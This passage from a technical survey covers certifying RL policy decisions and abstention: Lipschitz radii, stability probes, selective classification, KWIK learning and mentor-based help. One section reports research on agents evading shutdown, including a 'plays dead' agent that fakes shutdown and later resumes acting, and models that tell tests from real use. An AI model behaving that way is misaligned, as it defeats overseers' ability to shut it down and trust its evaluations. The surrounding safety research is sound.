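*Lπ* makes sense for a policy that sets a steering angle, which can change gradually. A taxi's policy chooses either to pick up a passenger or to drive, so it stays constant over some region and then jumps. On a continuous range of states, no finite *Lπ* can bound the jump. Rachelson and Lagoudakis therefore work locally and set *Lπ* to zero wherever the policy keeps choosing the same action, which reduces the condition to γ*Lp* < 1.

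That shortcut can fail because the value of an action also depends on what the policy does later. Two neighboring states may lead to next states on opposite sides of a jump in the policy. If the policy's actions on the two sides differ in value, the values in the original two states can also differ sharply, even though the policy chose the same action in both.

Gelada and colleagues prove a version for optimal play that puts no smoothness condition on the policy. It gives *L* = *Lr* / (1 − γ*Lp*). Under optimal play, the value of a state is the highest of its action values, and the highest of several quantities can't change faster than the fastest-changing of them. The optimal policy still jumps between actions, but only where those actions are equally good, so the value doesn't jump.

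Rachelson and Lagoudakis rank actions by the values of the *current* policy, meaning how well things go if the agent takes the action once and then follows that policy. This suits their purpose, which is to improve a policy step by step, but an action can rank first and still be wrong. If a taxi will always drive north after its first move, for example, picking up the passenger on Red is worth no more than hitting the wall, because no delivery will follow. Using the optimal values and the constant from Gelada and colleagues removes this limitation, because the same radius formula then applies to the optimal action.

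### Why the converse fails

The theorem shows that an optimal policy must be stable around any state where one action is best by a wide margin, because that action is also best in nearby states. Stability doesn't imply that a policy's action is correct, since a policy that takes the same action everywhere is perfectly stable but wrong wherever a different action is best.

More smoothness assumptions don't exclude this policy. Its *Lπ* is zero, and Gelada and colleagues show that its values satisfy the same Lipschitz bound as the optimal values. Simeone gives a similar example from forecasting. A forecaster that ignores its observations and always reports the average frequencies is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts give the user no information about the case at hand.

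What the reversed argument lacks is a verified state, a state whose best action someone has established independently of the policy. With one, the argument goes through:

1. In the verified state *v*, action *a* is best, with a gap of Δ.
2. Action values change by at most *L* per unit of distance.
3. The new state *s* lies less than Δ / (2*L*) from *v*.
4. So *a* is also the best action in *s*.
5. The policy chooses *a* in *s*, so it is correct there.

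None of these steps uses stability. Verification and smoothness establish that *a* is the right action in *s*. The policy passes if it chooses *a* there, even if it keeps switching actions between *v* and *s*, and it fails if it chooses anything else, however stable it is. At most, a proof of stability saves the tester from querying the policy in every state near *v*, which is usually a small part of the work.

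Verification takes the most work, and the tester has to verify the gap as well as the action, since a gap close to zero gives a radius close to zero. Rachelson and Lagoudakis do this by simulation. They try each action from the state, follow the current policy after that, and compare the total rewards. One run per action is enough if nothing is random; otherwise, the comparison takes many runs and a statistical test. Even then, the runs establish the ranking only for the current policy, so a tester who wants the optimal action needs a planner or some other source of near-perfect play.

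The number of verified states needed can also grow quickly as more numbers are used to describe a state. If every state had a radius of 0.11, five verified states would cover a line of length 1. If each state were described by six numbers between 0 and 1, and distance were the largest difference in any one of them, covering the whole space would take 5⁶ = 15,625 verified states. With ten numbers, it would take almost ten million.

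Real gaps also shrink to zero where the best action changes, and the radius shrinks with them, so no finite set of verified states can cover every state up to such a boundary. In the pendulum experiment, each policy consisted of 8,000 balls, even though a state there has only two numbers, the tilt and its speed. Many of the balls were tiny even in the middle of large areas with a single best action, because the actions were almost equally good there.

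Treating each newly certified state as verified and repeating the argument from there doesn't extend the certified region. At a distance *x* from *v*, the argument proves only a gap of Δ − 2*Lx*, which gives a radius of Δ / (2*L*) − *x* and so reaches no farther from *v* than the original radius. Yoon and Kim make the related point that closeness of action values isn't transitive, since two states may each be close to a third without being close to each other. A region like the ones STACHE finds, where the policy's action stays the same through a long chain of small changes, can therefore extend far beyond what a verified state at one end supports.

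### Errors near a boundary and errors far from one

A small example shows which errors a stability probe can find on its own. States are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct action is "left" below 0.5 and "right" above it. The agent abstains whenever its policy would choose a different action at any state within 0.02 of the current one.

| Policy | Error rate before | Abstains on | Coverage | Error rate after |
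|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0.51 | 1% | 0.49–0.53 | 96% | 0% |
| Switches at 0.60 | 10% | 0.58–0.62 | 96% | 8.3% |
| Always left | 50% | Nothing | 100% | 50% |
| Switches at 0.50, actions swapped | 100% | 0.48–0.52 | 96% | 100% |

The policy that switches at 0.51 is wrong only between 0.50 and 0.51, and the probe removes all of those errors. The policy that switches at 0.60 is wrong everywhere from 0.50 to 0.60. Here the probe removes only the errors from 0.58 to 0.60, along with an equal number of correct decisions just above 0.60. This leaves 8 points of error in 96 points of coverage, or 8.3%.

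With a wider probe distance of 0.1, the agent would make no errors, but it would abstain on states from 0.50 to 0.70, which account for 20% of its decisions. Half of those decisions would have been correct. But choosing that distance requires knowing how far the policy's boundary is from the true one, which can't be determined from the policy's behavior.

In general, a probe of radius *r* catches an error only if the policy switches actions within *r* of it. The probe can therefore detect an exception that the policy shouldn't have made, but not one that the policy never learned. If the policy wrongly goes right between 0.20 and 0.23, it switches at both ends of that stretch and the probe catches the whole of it. If right is the correct action between 0.20 and 0.23 but the policy goes left throughout, there is no switch and the probe catches nothing, however narrow the stretch is.

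A verified state works on either kind. Suppose the gap between the two actions grows by 2*L* per unit of distance from 0.5, the fastest rate the Lipschitz constant allows. A tester who verifies the state 0.55 then finds that right is best by 0.1*L*, which gives a radius of 0.05. That radius covers everything between 0.50 and 0.60, so for the policy that switches at 0.60, verifying this one state exposes the entire error, while the probe found a fifth of it. If the gap grew half as fast, the radius would be 0.025 and the same state would expose half of the error.

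### When a flip is harmless

Turning the theorem around correctly gives a result about instability. If an *optimal* policy takes action *a* in state *s* and a different action *b* in a state *t* at distance *r*, the gap between the two actions in *s* is at most 2*Lr*. Writing *Q* for the optimal action values,

*Q*(*s*, *b*) ≥ *Q*(*t*, *b*) − *Lr* ≥ *Q*(*t*, *a*) − *Lr* ≥ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − 2*Lr*.

The first and last steps use the Lipschitz constant, and the middle step holds because *b* is the best action in *t*. With *L* = 1.82 and *r* = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.073, so the agent loses no more than that from a single choice between the two actions in *s*.

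But an agent may make the same slightly inferior choice repeatedly, so Yoon and Kim bound the total loss. They divide the possible beliefs into cells within which no optimal action value varies by more than ε, and let the agent use one action for each cell. The resulting policy loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ) compared with the optimal one. The same argument works for states. With ε = 0.036 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.72, about ten times the limit for a single choice.

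All this holds for an optimal policy, but a tester doesn't know whether a trained policy is optimal. A trained policy may flip where the gap is large, and then one of its two actions is a serious mistake. An observer can't tell from the flip alone whether this has happened, but can with a verified state, because any different action inside that state's influence radius is wrong.

Ties need separate treatment because they make both the gap and the radius zero. Rachelson and Lagoudakis suggest working with the set of tied actions. The relevant gap is then between those actions and the best action outside the set, and within the corresponding radius the best action always belongs to the set. For the taxi diagonally across from its passenger, the set is north and east, so only a flip to another action, such as west, is a mistake.

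An optimal policy may also choose at random among tied actions. A probe that records one action per query would show instability even if the tester queried the same state repeatedly. In a game such as rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a capable opponent has to be random. For such policies, the tester should compare action probabilities rather than sampled actions.

### Agreement among all smooth classifiers

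Verified states can also support a certificate when the true smoothness of the task is unknown, but the certificate then proves something weaker. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) describes an image classification system that can request the correct labels for a few images from a fixed pool. The system considers every classifier that fits those labels and satisfies a given Lipschitz constant. It labels another image only if all of those classifiers agree on it, and otherwise abstains.

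The test uses margins. The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score of any other class, so a class with a negative margin can't be the answer. Each labeled image comes with a lower limit *m* on the margin of its correct class, which implies that every other class has a margin of −*m* or less there. At a distance *d*, with a Lipschitz constant *L* for the margins, two limits follow:

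- The margin of the labeled image's own class is at least *m* − *Ld*.
- The margin of any other class is at most *Ld* − *m*.

The system uses the tightest limits that the labeled images provide. It assigns a label if only one class can still have a margin of zero or more, or if one class's lower limit exceeds the upper limits of all the others.

Suppose an image is labeled "cat" with *m* = 1, and *L* = 2. For another image at a distance of 0.3, every class other than cat has a margin of at most −0.4, so the label has to be cat. At a distance of 0.6, that upper bound rises to +0.2. Some allowed classifier could answer "dog", so the system abstains unless other labeled images rule that out. The cat label settles the answer only for images closer than *m* / *L*, which is 0.5 here. This distance is another form of the influence radius, since the difference between two values can change twice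 as fast as either one.

Khosravani tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. The percentages are the share of the pool that the system could label.

| How the system chose images to label | CIFAR-10, 50 labels | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | SVHN, 131 labels | SVHN, 1,302 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover as much of the pool as possible | 80% | 85% | 78% | 61% |
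| At random | 51% | 85% | 68% | 84% |
| Farthest from those already chosen | 14% | 42% | 34% | 58% |

Labeling 80% of 10,000 images from 50 labels is impressive, but the distances came from a network already trained on the datasets' separate training images. More labels can also reduce coverage, as they do for SVHN in the first row, because each new set of labels produces a new classifier with different margins and a different Lipschitz constant.

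Khosravani says that the method certifies agreement, and that agreement implies correctness only under further assumptions, such as clear separation between the classes. If a dog lies within 0.3 of that labeled cat, every allowed classifier wrongly labels it a cat. For agreement to guarantee correctness, the true rule must be among those being compared, as in El-Yaniv and Wiener's proof. Here the limits on smoothness and margin come from a trained classifier, and the true rule may not satisfy them.

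The paper also proves that the system can't certify more labels by reusing the ones it has already certified. Adding them to the labeled set, with the margins that the certificate guarantees, doesn't change the set of allowed classifiers.

### Stability plus a rough guide

A verified state with a known gap is a demanding requirement. Results on self-training, in which a model learns from labels that another model has guessed, require much weaker information about the right answers but a stronger assumption about how the cases are distributed. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that a classifier is accurate if it is consistent across neighboring examples and mostly agrees with a rough labeler that is right on more than two thirds of each class.

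The result assumes expansion. If you take any small set of examples from one class and add all their neighbors from that class, the enlarged set must be at least *c* times as large as the original, measured by how often such examples occur. This must hold with *c* greater than 3 for every set up to the size of the labeler's errors in its worst class.

Suppose a classifier never changes its answer between neighbors, the labeler is wrong on 10% of a class, and the classifier repeats half of those mistakes, on 5% of the class. If *c* is 6, the neighbors of that 5% make up at least 30% of the class, and the classifier is wrong on all of them because it gives neighbors the same answer. The labeler is wrong on only 10%, so the classifier disagrees with it on at least 20% of the class where the labeler is right. The classifier also disagrees on the 5% where it avoided the labeler's mistakes, which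 brings the total to at least 25%. A classifier that disagrees with the labeler on only 10% of the class therefore can't be repeating half of the labeler's mistakes.

Wei and colleagues turn this into a bound for any classifier:

error ≤ *D*(*c* + 1)/(*c* − 1) + 2*Rc*/(*c* − 1) − *e*

*D* is the share of examples on which the classifier and the labeler disagree, *R* is the share on which a permitted small change alters the classifier's answer, and *e* is the labeler's error rate. The constant *c* in the formula can't exceed 1 divided by the labeler's highest error rate in any class.

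With *c* = 6 and a labeler that is wrong on 10% of every class, a perfectly consistent classifier that disagrees with the labeler on 10% of examples has an error rate of at most 4%. If small changes altered the classifier's answer on 5% of examples, the limit would rise to 16%. The bound also correctly gives no useful assurance about a classifier that always gives the same answer. With two equally common classes, such a classifier is perfectly consistent but disagrees with the labeler half of the time, so the limit is 60%.

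A second assumption, separation, is that few examples have neighbors from another class. Without it, even a perfect classifier would be inconsistent, and training it for consistency would make it less accurate.

Wei and colleagues also analyze consistency without a labeler. If the classifier has to use every class often enough, which rules out a constant answer, expansion and separation still ensure that it sorts the examples into the right groups. But without labels, it can't determine which group belongs to which class, so the guarantee holds only up to a renaming of the classes. An agent must also match each group of states to the right action. The policy with swapped actions in the table above groups the states perfectly but chooses the wrong action in every state.

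To apply the theorem to a policy, a tester would treat all the states with the same best action as one class. The assumptions are then hard to meet. In the example on a line, the policy that switches at 0.60 is wrong from 0.50 to 0.60. Adding all the states within 0.02 that have the same correct action extends this stretch to 0.62, which makes it 1.2 times as large, far below 3. Expansion is much more plausible for data with many dimensions, where a small step can reach a large share of the other examples. In Taxi, separation fails for pickups if neighbors include states with the taxi one square away, because the correct action there is to drive.

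Expansion is also hard to check because it concerns all the examples that could occur, and those in a finite sample are usually too far apart to be neighbors. Wei and colleagues tested whether it was plausible on images from a generative model, which let them search beyond a fixed sample. The guarantee also limits only the average error rate, so any particular decision could still be wrong.

### From one environment to a similar one

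The same question arises for whole environments. If an agent behaves safely in testing, will it behave safely in a slightly different setting? Here the tested environment corresponds to the verified state. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study this question for one kind of safety, whether an agent eventually lets itself be shut down. They model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave.

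They measure similarity with a bisimulation distance, which counts two states as close if the same actions earn similar rewards in both and lead to states that are themselves close. Gelada and colleagues point out that two screens in the video game *Asteroids* that differ only in the color of the rocks have a distance of zero, however many pixels differ. The definition guarantees that states close to each other have similar optimal values. But computing the distance requires the rewards and consequences of every action, which a tester often doesn't know. Gunter and colleagues compare two environments by matching each state with its closest counterpart in the other environment and taking the largest distance between matched states.

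Their first result concerns agents that are close to optimal for a known reward. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal in the tested environment shuts down after at most *N* steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down after at most *N* + 1 steps on average. The result requires the safe states in the new environment to be isolated, meaning no other state lies too close to them.

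Without that condition the result is false. Gunter and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent "plays dead". They add a state that is almost identical to shutdown, where the agent can stay put and earn a tiny reward, with a tiny chance at each step of escaping back into the environment. They then redirect every path that used to end in shutdown to this new state. The change to the environment can be arbitrarily small, yet every nearly optimal policy now avoids real shutdown forever. If the chance of escape is one in a thousand per step, the agent appears to be shut down for about a thousand steps on average and then resumes acting.

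The distance is small because the two states differ very little in reward and in what happens next. But an agent can leave one and not the other, so smooth action values don't imply that safety varies smoothly.

Their second result covers a fixed policy whose action probabilities change at a limited rate, and they have language models in mind. Here the chance of eventual shutdown can't fall faster than a certain rate as the environment changes, at least for small enough changes. The rate depends on λ, which is roughly the share of probability that remains outside shutdown after each further step. With a single safe state, it is

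1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)).

For λ = 0.9, this factor is 110, so a total change of 0.001 could lower the chance of shutdown by up to 11 percentage points. For λ = 0.99, it is 10,100. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for an agent that takes longer to shut down.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems permit may be too small to matter in practice. Their definition of safety is also narrow. An agent still counts as safe if it resists shutdown for a while and gives in later, and adding a small random chance of shutdown to every step makes any agent "safe". For language models, they measure the distance between two inputs by how differently the model represents them internally. They say that a more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so it represents the two more differently, and the guarantee that links them weakens.

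## Abstaining on unstable decisions

An operator who can't prove that a decision is correct still has to choose whether to let the agent make it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule when the probability of error is known. If the penalty for an error is 1, the agent should abstain whenever the probability of error exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

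Suppose an error costs $100 and passing a decision to a person costs $20. The agent should then abstain whenever its chance of error is above 20%. Take five decisions with different chances of error:

| Chance of error | Expected cost of acting | Cost of abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 | $20 | Act |
| 10% | $10 | $20 | Act |
| 15% | $15 | $20 | Act |
| 30% | $30 | $20 | Abstain |
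| 60% | $60 | $20 | Abstain |

Following the rule costs $67 on average, compared with $117 for always acting and $100 for always abstaining.

The cost of abstaining has to include the expert's mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version of the rule that defers only when the agent's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Suppose the $20 consists of $15 for asking and $5 for the expert's usual 5% chance of making a $100 mistake. If the last decision in the table is so hard that the expert would be wrong half of the time, deferring it costs $65, so the agent should act even though it will probably be wrong.

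Some operators can't say how bad abstaining is compared with making an error, but can say what error rate they will tolerate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) then defines the best strategy as the one with the highest coverage that keeps selective risk within the limit. With a limit of 10%, the agent can act on the first three decisions, where its average chance of error is 9%. Adding the fourth would raise the average to about 14%.

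Some errors are also worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general form of Chow's rule, which compares the penalty for abstaining with the expected loss. In the Taxi state on Red, driving into the wall loses 1 point compared with picking up the passenger, and an illegal drop-off loses 10. A 60% chance of hitting the wall therefore loses 0.6 points on average, while a 10% chance of the drop-off loses a full point. If abstaining loses 0.8 points, the agent should risk the wall but not the drop-off. A stability score can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure how many points a mistake would lose.

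### Using stability in place of the probability

Nobody knows the true error probabilities of a trained policy, so an operator has to use a proxy, such as a stability score with a threshold. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes this approach from training a model to answer "I don't know". The operator can change the threshold at any time, whereas a model that learned to answer "I don't know" does so based on its training examples.

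*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A tester could similarly set a separate stability threshold for each action. In the five Taxi measurements from STACHE, requiring a region of at least 3 states for pickups and 10 for moves would accept all three correct decisions and reject both wrong ones. But it's easy to find thresholds that fit five known answers, so this is only a reason to try the idea on new decisions.

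A score can rank errors below correct decisions without being a probability. Suppose a tester finds that decisions with 90% stability are right only 70% of the time, and relabels the scores to match the observed accuracy. Chow's rule needs the relabeled scores because it compares them with a threshold set by the penalty for abstaining. But relabeling keeps the decisions in the same order, so the error rate at any given coverage doesn't change. Lowering it requires information that changes the order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, find that order-preserving rescaling does little to improve selective performance.

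### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how well a score ranks decisions. The tester takes decisions whose correctness is known and sorts them from most to least stable, then lowers the threshold step by step and plots the error rate among the accepted decisions against coverage.

Rabanser and Papernot compare against a perfect ordering, which ranks every correct decision ahead of every error. If an agent is right on a share *a* of its decisions, this ordering gives no errors up to a coverage of *a*. At a higher coverage *c*, the error rate is 1 − *a*/*c*.

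The agent in the earlier example gets three of its ten decisions wrong. Score A ranks these errors 2nd, 7th and 9th most stable, and score B ranks them 5th, 6th and 7th.

| Coverage | Error rate, score A | Error rate, score B | Error rate, perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 17% | 33% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 38% | 13% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

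An operator who needs only four decisions should use score B, and one who needs six should use score A. The AUROC, a common summary number, is the same for both scores. It is the probability that a score ranks a random error as more suspect than a random correct decision, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three errors and seven correct decisions make 3 × 7 = 21 pairs, and each score ranks 12 of them correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.57.

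*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarizes the curve by the area under it, where lower is better, and also reports the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage. These error rates are probably more useful than the area to an operator who already knows roughly how many decisions the agent has to make.

A better score can't always close the gap between the curve and the one a perfect ordering would produce. Rabanser and Papernot list several causes of the gap besides the score, including partly random outcomes, a model too weak for the task, and conditions that have changed since testing. The curve also doesn't guarantee the error rate on new decisions, but conformal risk control is designed to.

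### Agreement among rules

El-Yaniv and Wiener's method acts only where all the rules that fit the training examples agree. It needs no score, but the true rule must be among the candidates. They also prove that no other method with guaranteed zero error can act more often, because when two rules that fit the examples disagree about a case, either could be the true one and any answer risks an error.

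For a finite list of *N* rules and *m* training examples, they prove that with probability 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (*N* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

(If the number of possible cases is smaller, *N* is that number instead.) With 100 rules and δ = 5%, 100 examples guarantee only 28% coverage, but 1,000 examples guarantee 93%. With 10,000 rules, 1,000 examples don't guarantee any coverage.

The method doesn't always have to list the rules. If each rule is a straight line that separates two classes of points, the method can add the new case to the training set, first with one label and then with the other. If a line can still separate the classes both times, the surviving rules give the new case different labels, so the method abstains.

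El-Yaniv and Wiener compare many rules on a single case, while a stability probe compares one policy's actions across many states. In the earlier example on a line, the correct action is left below 0.5 and right above it. If the correct actions at 0.3 and 0.7 have been verified, and the candidates are all the rules that switch once from left to right, then the rules that fit switch somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The method therefore abstains between those points and makes no errors on the other 60% of states. The verified state at 0.7 also rules out the policy that always goes left, which the stability probe accepted everywhere.

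Now suppose right is also the correct action between 0.20 and 0.23. No rule with a single switch can represent this exception, so the surviving rules all give left there, which is wrong.

Engineers often approximate this kind of agreement with an ensemble, a group of networks trained from different random starts. But a few networks are a small sample of the rules that fit the data, so they can agree even where other such rules would give a different answer.

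*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops the assumption that some candidate is perfect. Under a technical condition on the losses, a system that abstains in a suitable region can match the best candidate's performance, and that region shrinks as the data grow. However, the system will still often be wrong if the best candidate is often wrong.

### Agents that know what they know

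Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) proposed a similar standard earlier, in *Knows What It Knows*, with reinforcement learning in mind. For each case, the learner either predicts the answer or says "I don't know" and then observes the answer. The probability that any prediction in a run is off by more than ε must be at most δ, a small number. The number of times the learner can say "I don't know" must also be limited. The standard must hold for any sequence of cases, because an agent's own actions affect which cases it meets.

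The main example is an agent that repeatedly chooses one of three routes. Three numbers describe each road, and the road's cost is a weighted sum of them, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It tries the middle route, which costs 13 in total, and learns that roads described by (1, 1, 1) cost 3 and a road described by (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of (1, 1, 1) fit these observations perfectly and predict a cost of 14 for each of the other two routes. An agent that trusted these weights would take the middle route forever.

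A learner that knows what it knows predicts a cost only when it follows from the data. The bottom route has a road described by (0, 1, 1), which must cost 3 − 1 = 2, so the agent can work out that this route costs 14. The top route has roads described by (0, 0, 1), whose cost the agent can't work out from what it has seen. It provisionally assumes they cost 0 and tries the route, which turns out to cost 12. With three unknown weights, the agent can take a worse route at most three times.

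When the list of possible rules is finite and the observations contain no noise, the learner can predict only when all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and observes the outcome, which eliminates at least one rule. Li and colleagues imagine a bar with one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them. Ten patrons can form 1,024 different groups, but there are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. The learner therefore has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times before it can always predict whether there will be a fight.

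Randomness makes learning slower. To estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the learner has to output "I don't know" about 185 times.

A learner that must never make a mistake can also end up abstaining very often. Suppose the answer is yes only if certain conditions all hold, and the learner doesn't know which of *n* possible conditions matter. If mistakes are allowed, it can guess "no" when unsure and will be wrong at most *n* + 1 times. Without any mistakes, it can need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) abstentions. With 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes or roughly a million abstentions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies how allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of abstentions.

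The framework shares El-Yaniv and Wiener's main assumption. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) points out that its standard version covers only learners that can represent the actual environment exactly.

### Abstaining where good policies disagree

In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) don't assume that any candidate policy is perfect. They study single decisions between two options, such as whether to give a patient a treatment. The data record each past patient's characteristics, whether they got the treatment and how they did, but not how they would have done under the other option.

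If the chance of treatment for each patient is known, the method works as follows:

1. Split the records in half. Use one half to estimate how well each policy would have done, and find the best. An outcome counts for more if the patient was unlikely to get that option, so a patient with a one-in-four chance of treatment who got it counts four times.
2. Keep every policy whose estimated result is nearly as good as the best.
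3. Turn each of these into a policy that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
4. Use the other half of the records to choose the abstaining policy with the highest value.

Abstaining earns the average of the two options' outcomes, as a coin toss would, plus a small bonus *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.05. If the options lead to average outcomes of 0.60 and 0.56, abstaining earns 0.58 + 0.05 = 0.63, which is more than either option. If they lead to 0.80 and 0.40, abstaining earns 0.65, which is less than the better option. Abstaining is the best choice whenever the options differ by less than 2*p*, so the method can abstain on close cases, which take the most data to settle.

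Sawarni and colleagues measure regret, the amount by which the result falls short of the best policy in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, it is at most

(*d* log(*n*/*d*) + log(1/δ)) / (*p n* κ²).

Here *n* is the number of records, *d* measures the complexity of the policy class, and κ is the smallest chance that any patient had of getting either option. The result requires that *d* is finite, that κ is above zero, and that no hidden factor affected both who got the treatment and patients' outcomes. If the chances of treatment are unknown, the method has to estimate them, and the fast rate holds only if the estimates improve quickly enough with more data.

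Ignoring the logarithm, four times as much data cuts this bound to a quarter. Without a bonus, the bound shrinks only with the square root of *n*, so the same increase cuts it in half. The faster rate therefore requires that whoever takes over when the method abstains does better than a coin toss. The bound also covers only average results compared with the best policy in the class. If all the good policies make the same mistake about some group of patients, they agree, and the method acts instead of abstaining.

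In simulations, Sawarni and colleagues used an existing baseline policy wherever their method abstained, and adopted the combination only if it passed a statistical test. With 500 records or fewer, testing the policy with the best estimated result worked better. With 1,000 or more, their method found improvements more often. The chance of wrongly adopting a worse policy stayed at or below the intended 5%.

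### Storing the margin with the state

Researchers often simplify a large task by merging states that have the same best action. *Uncertainty-Aware Policy-Preserving Abstractions with Abstention for One-Shot Decisions* (Tanwisuth and Leja, 2025) argues that this discards how much better that action is. If south is best by 5 points in one state and by 0.1 in another, the usual method can merge them. The paper proposes storing the decision margin, the action's lead over the alternatives, as part of the state's description and having the system abstain when the margin is small.

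They name three problems that their position paper leaves open:

- Computational: how to calculate margins efficiently when there are many possible actions.
- Statistical: how to learn what margin each state requires without knowing the true rewards or the cost of deferring.
- Epistemic: how to set the threshold when people are uncertain or disagree about the costs of errors and of deferring.

The epistemic problem also affects Chow's rule, because the rule needs a penalty for abstaining. Tanwisuth and Leja suggest these problems may be limits on optimization itself, not just technical gaps.

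If the true margin is 0.1, choosing the second-best action loses only 0.1, so the agent has little reason to call for help. A small margin is a warning sign mainly when it comes from estimates. Suppose the estimated values of two actions are 8.0 and 7.9, and each could be off by 0.5. The true values could then be 7.5 and 8.4, and choosing the action with the higher estimate would lose 0.9. If the estimates were 8 and 5 with the same possible error, the action with the higher estimate would certainly be better. A useful threshold for the margin therefore has to depend on the likely error in the estimates, which is hard to know for a neural network.

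### When abstaining changes what happens next

Most of these methods treat decisions as separate cases, but a reinforcement learning agent makes many in a row. If a person takes over for one step, the agent may end up in states that its own policy would rarely have reached. A risk-coverage curve drawn from the agent's ordinary runs doesn't account for those states. The choice of safe default also matters, because a robot that stands still whenever its decision is unstable may be in the same state at the next step and abstain again.

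Some errors are also impossible to undo. *ReDAct* (2026), a system in which a small language model passes uncertain decisions to a larger one, gives the example of stepping onto a lava tile, which can end the attempt. If every error were fatal, an agent with a 1% chance of error per decision would survive 200 decisions only 13% of the time. Waiting to see whether the agent needs help may provide more evidence, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes, but the agent could take an irreversible action in the meantime.

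This rules out the approach of the route-choosing agent, which tried a road because it didn't know the cost. If one of two untested actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, an agent on its own can't tell which is which. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore gives the agent a mentor who can show it what to do. The paper proves that even a mentor isn't enough in general, because in the worst case an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

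The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and experience must carry over between similar states, an assumption called local generalization. If the agent is in state *s* and copies what the mentor would do in another state *s′*, its chance of avoiding catastrophe may differ from the mentor's by at most *L* times the distance between the states. With *L* = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, the difference is at most one percentage point.

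Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that also have to earn reward. At each step:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. It also asks the mentor at random from time to time, so that it keeps learning.
2. The agent looks through its record of unfamiliar states in which it asked for help, and finds the nearest one where the mentor took the proposed action.
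3. If that state is within a distance ε, the agent takes the action.
4. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and adds the state to its record.

This neighborhood test compares the proposed action with the mentor's actions in nearby states and doesn't measure the agent's own stability. An untrained taxi agent that drives north into the wall from Red and from every state around it would pass a stability probe, but this test would make it ask for help because a competent mentor wouldn't have driven into the wall in any of those states.

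The mentor's demonstrations are used in much the same way as verified states, but they support a weaker conclusion. Because the mentor may be imperfect and nobody measures an action gap, the test limits how much worse the agent can do than the mentor but doesn't prove that the agent's action is best.

Over a long enough run, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. The total extra risk of catastrophe also goes to zero as the planned length of the run increases, because the agent uses a smaller ε for longer runs. These results hold even if the task has infinitely many states and never resets.

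How quickly this happens depends heavily on *n*, the count of numbers used to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the share of steps on which the agent asks in a run of *T* steps is *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). For a million steps, that is 3% when *n* is 1, 10% when *n* is 2 and 53% when *n* is 10. When *n* is 10, reducing the share to 10% would take 10²² steps. The bound on extra catastrophe risk shrinks slightly more slowly than this share.

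Local generalization is also a substantial assumption. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, two spots with very different risks would be neighbors under a distance based on size alone. The agent needs a way to recognize unfamiliar states, though it doesn't need to know *L*.

### Stopping when the expected value is too low

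*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies something close to Chow's rule at every step as a language model writes a long solution to a math problem. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and giving up at any point earns a fixed reward, say 0.3. The model gives up as soon as the expected value of continuing falls below that reward. Leaving aside an optional penalty for departing from a reference model, this value is the probability that the final answer will be correct.

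Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule never lowers expected reward compared with always finishing, and raises it whenever the model can reach a point where the value is too low. It isn't always the best rule, because waiting a step before deciding can earn more. Suppose an attempt has a 28% chance of success, and the next step will show either that its chance is 80% (which happens 35% of the time) or that it is hopeless. Giving up now earns 0.3. Taking one more step and giving up only if the attempt is hopeless earns an expected 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.475.

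They also prove that the rule is optimal if the underlying model is already the best possible one and there is no such penalty. In text generation, the only randomness is in the model's own choice of words, so waiting has no benefit with the best model. This doesn't hold for a robot whose environment involves chance, because the next step can be informative even under a perfect policy. The robot should then compare the reward for giving up now with the value of continuing while keeping the option to give up later.

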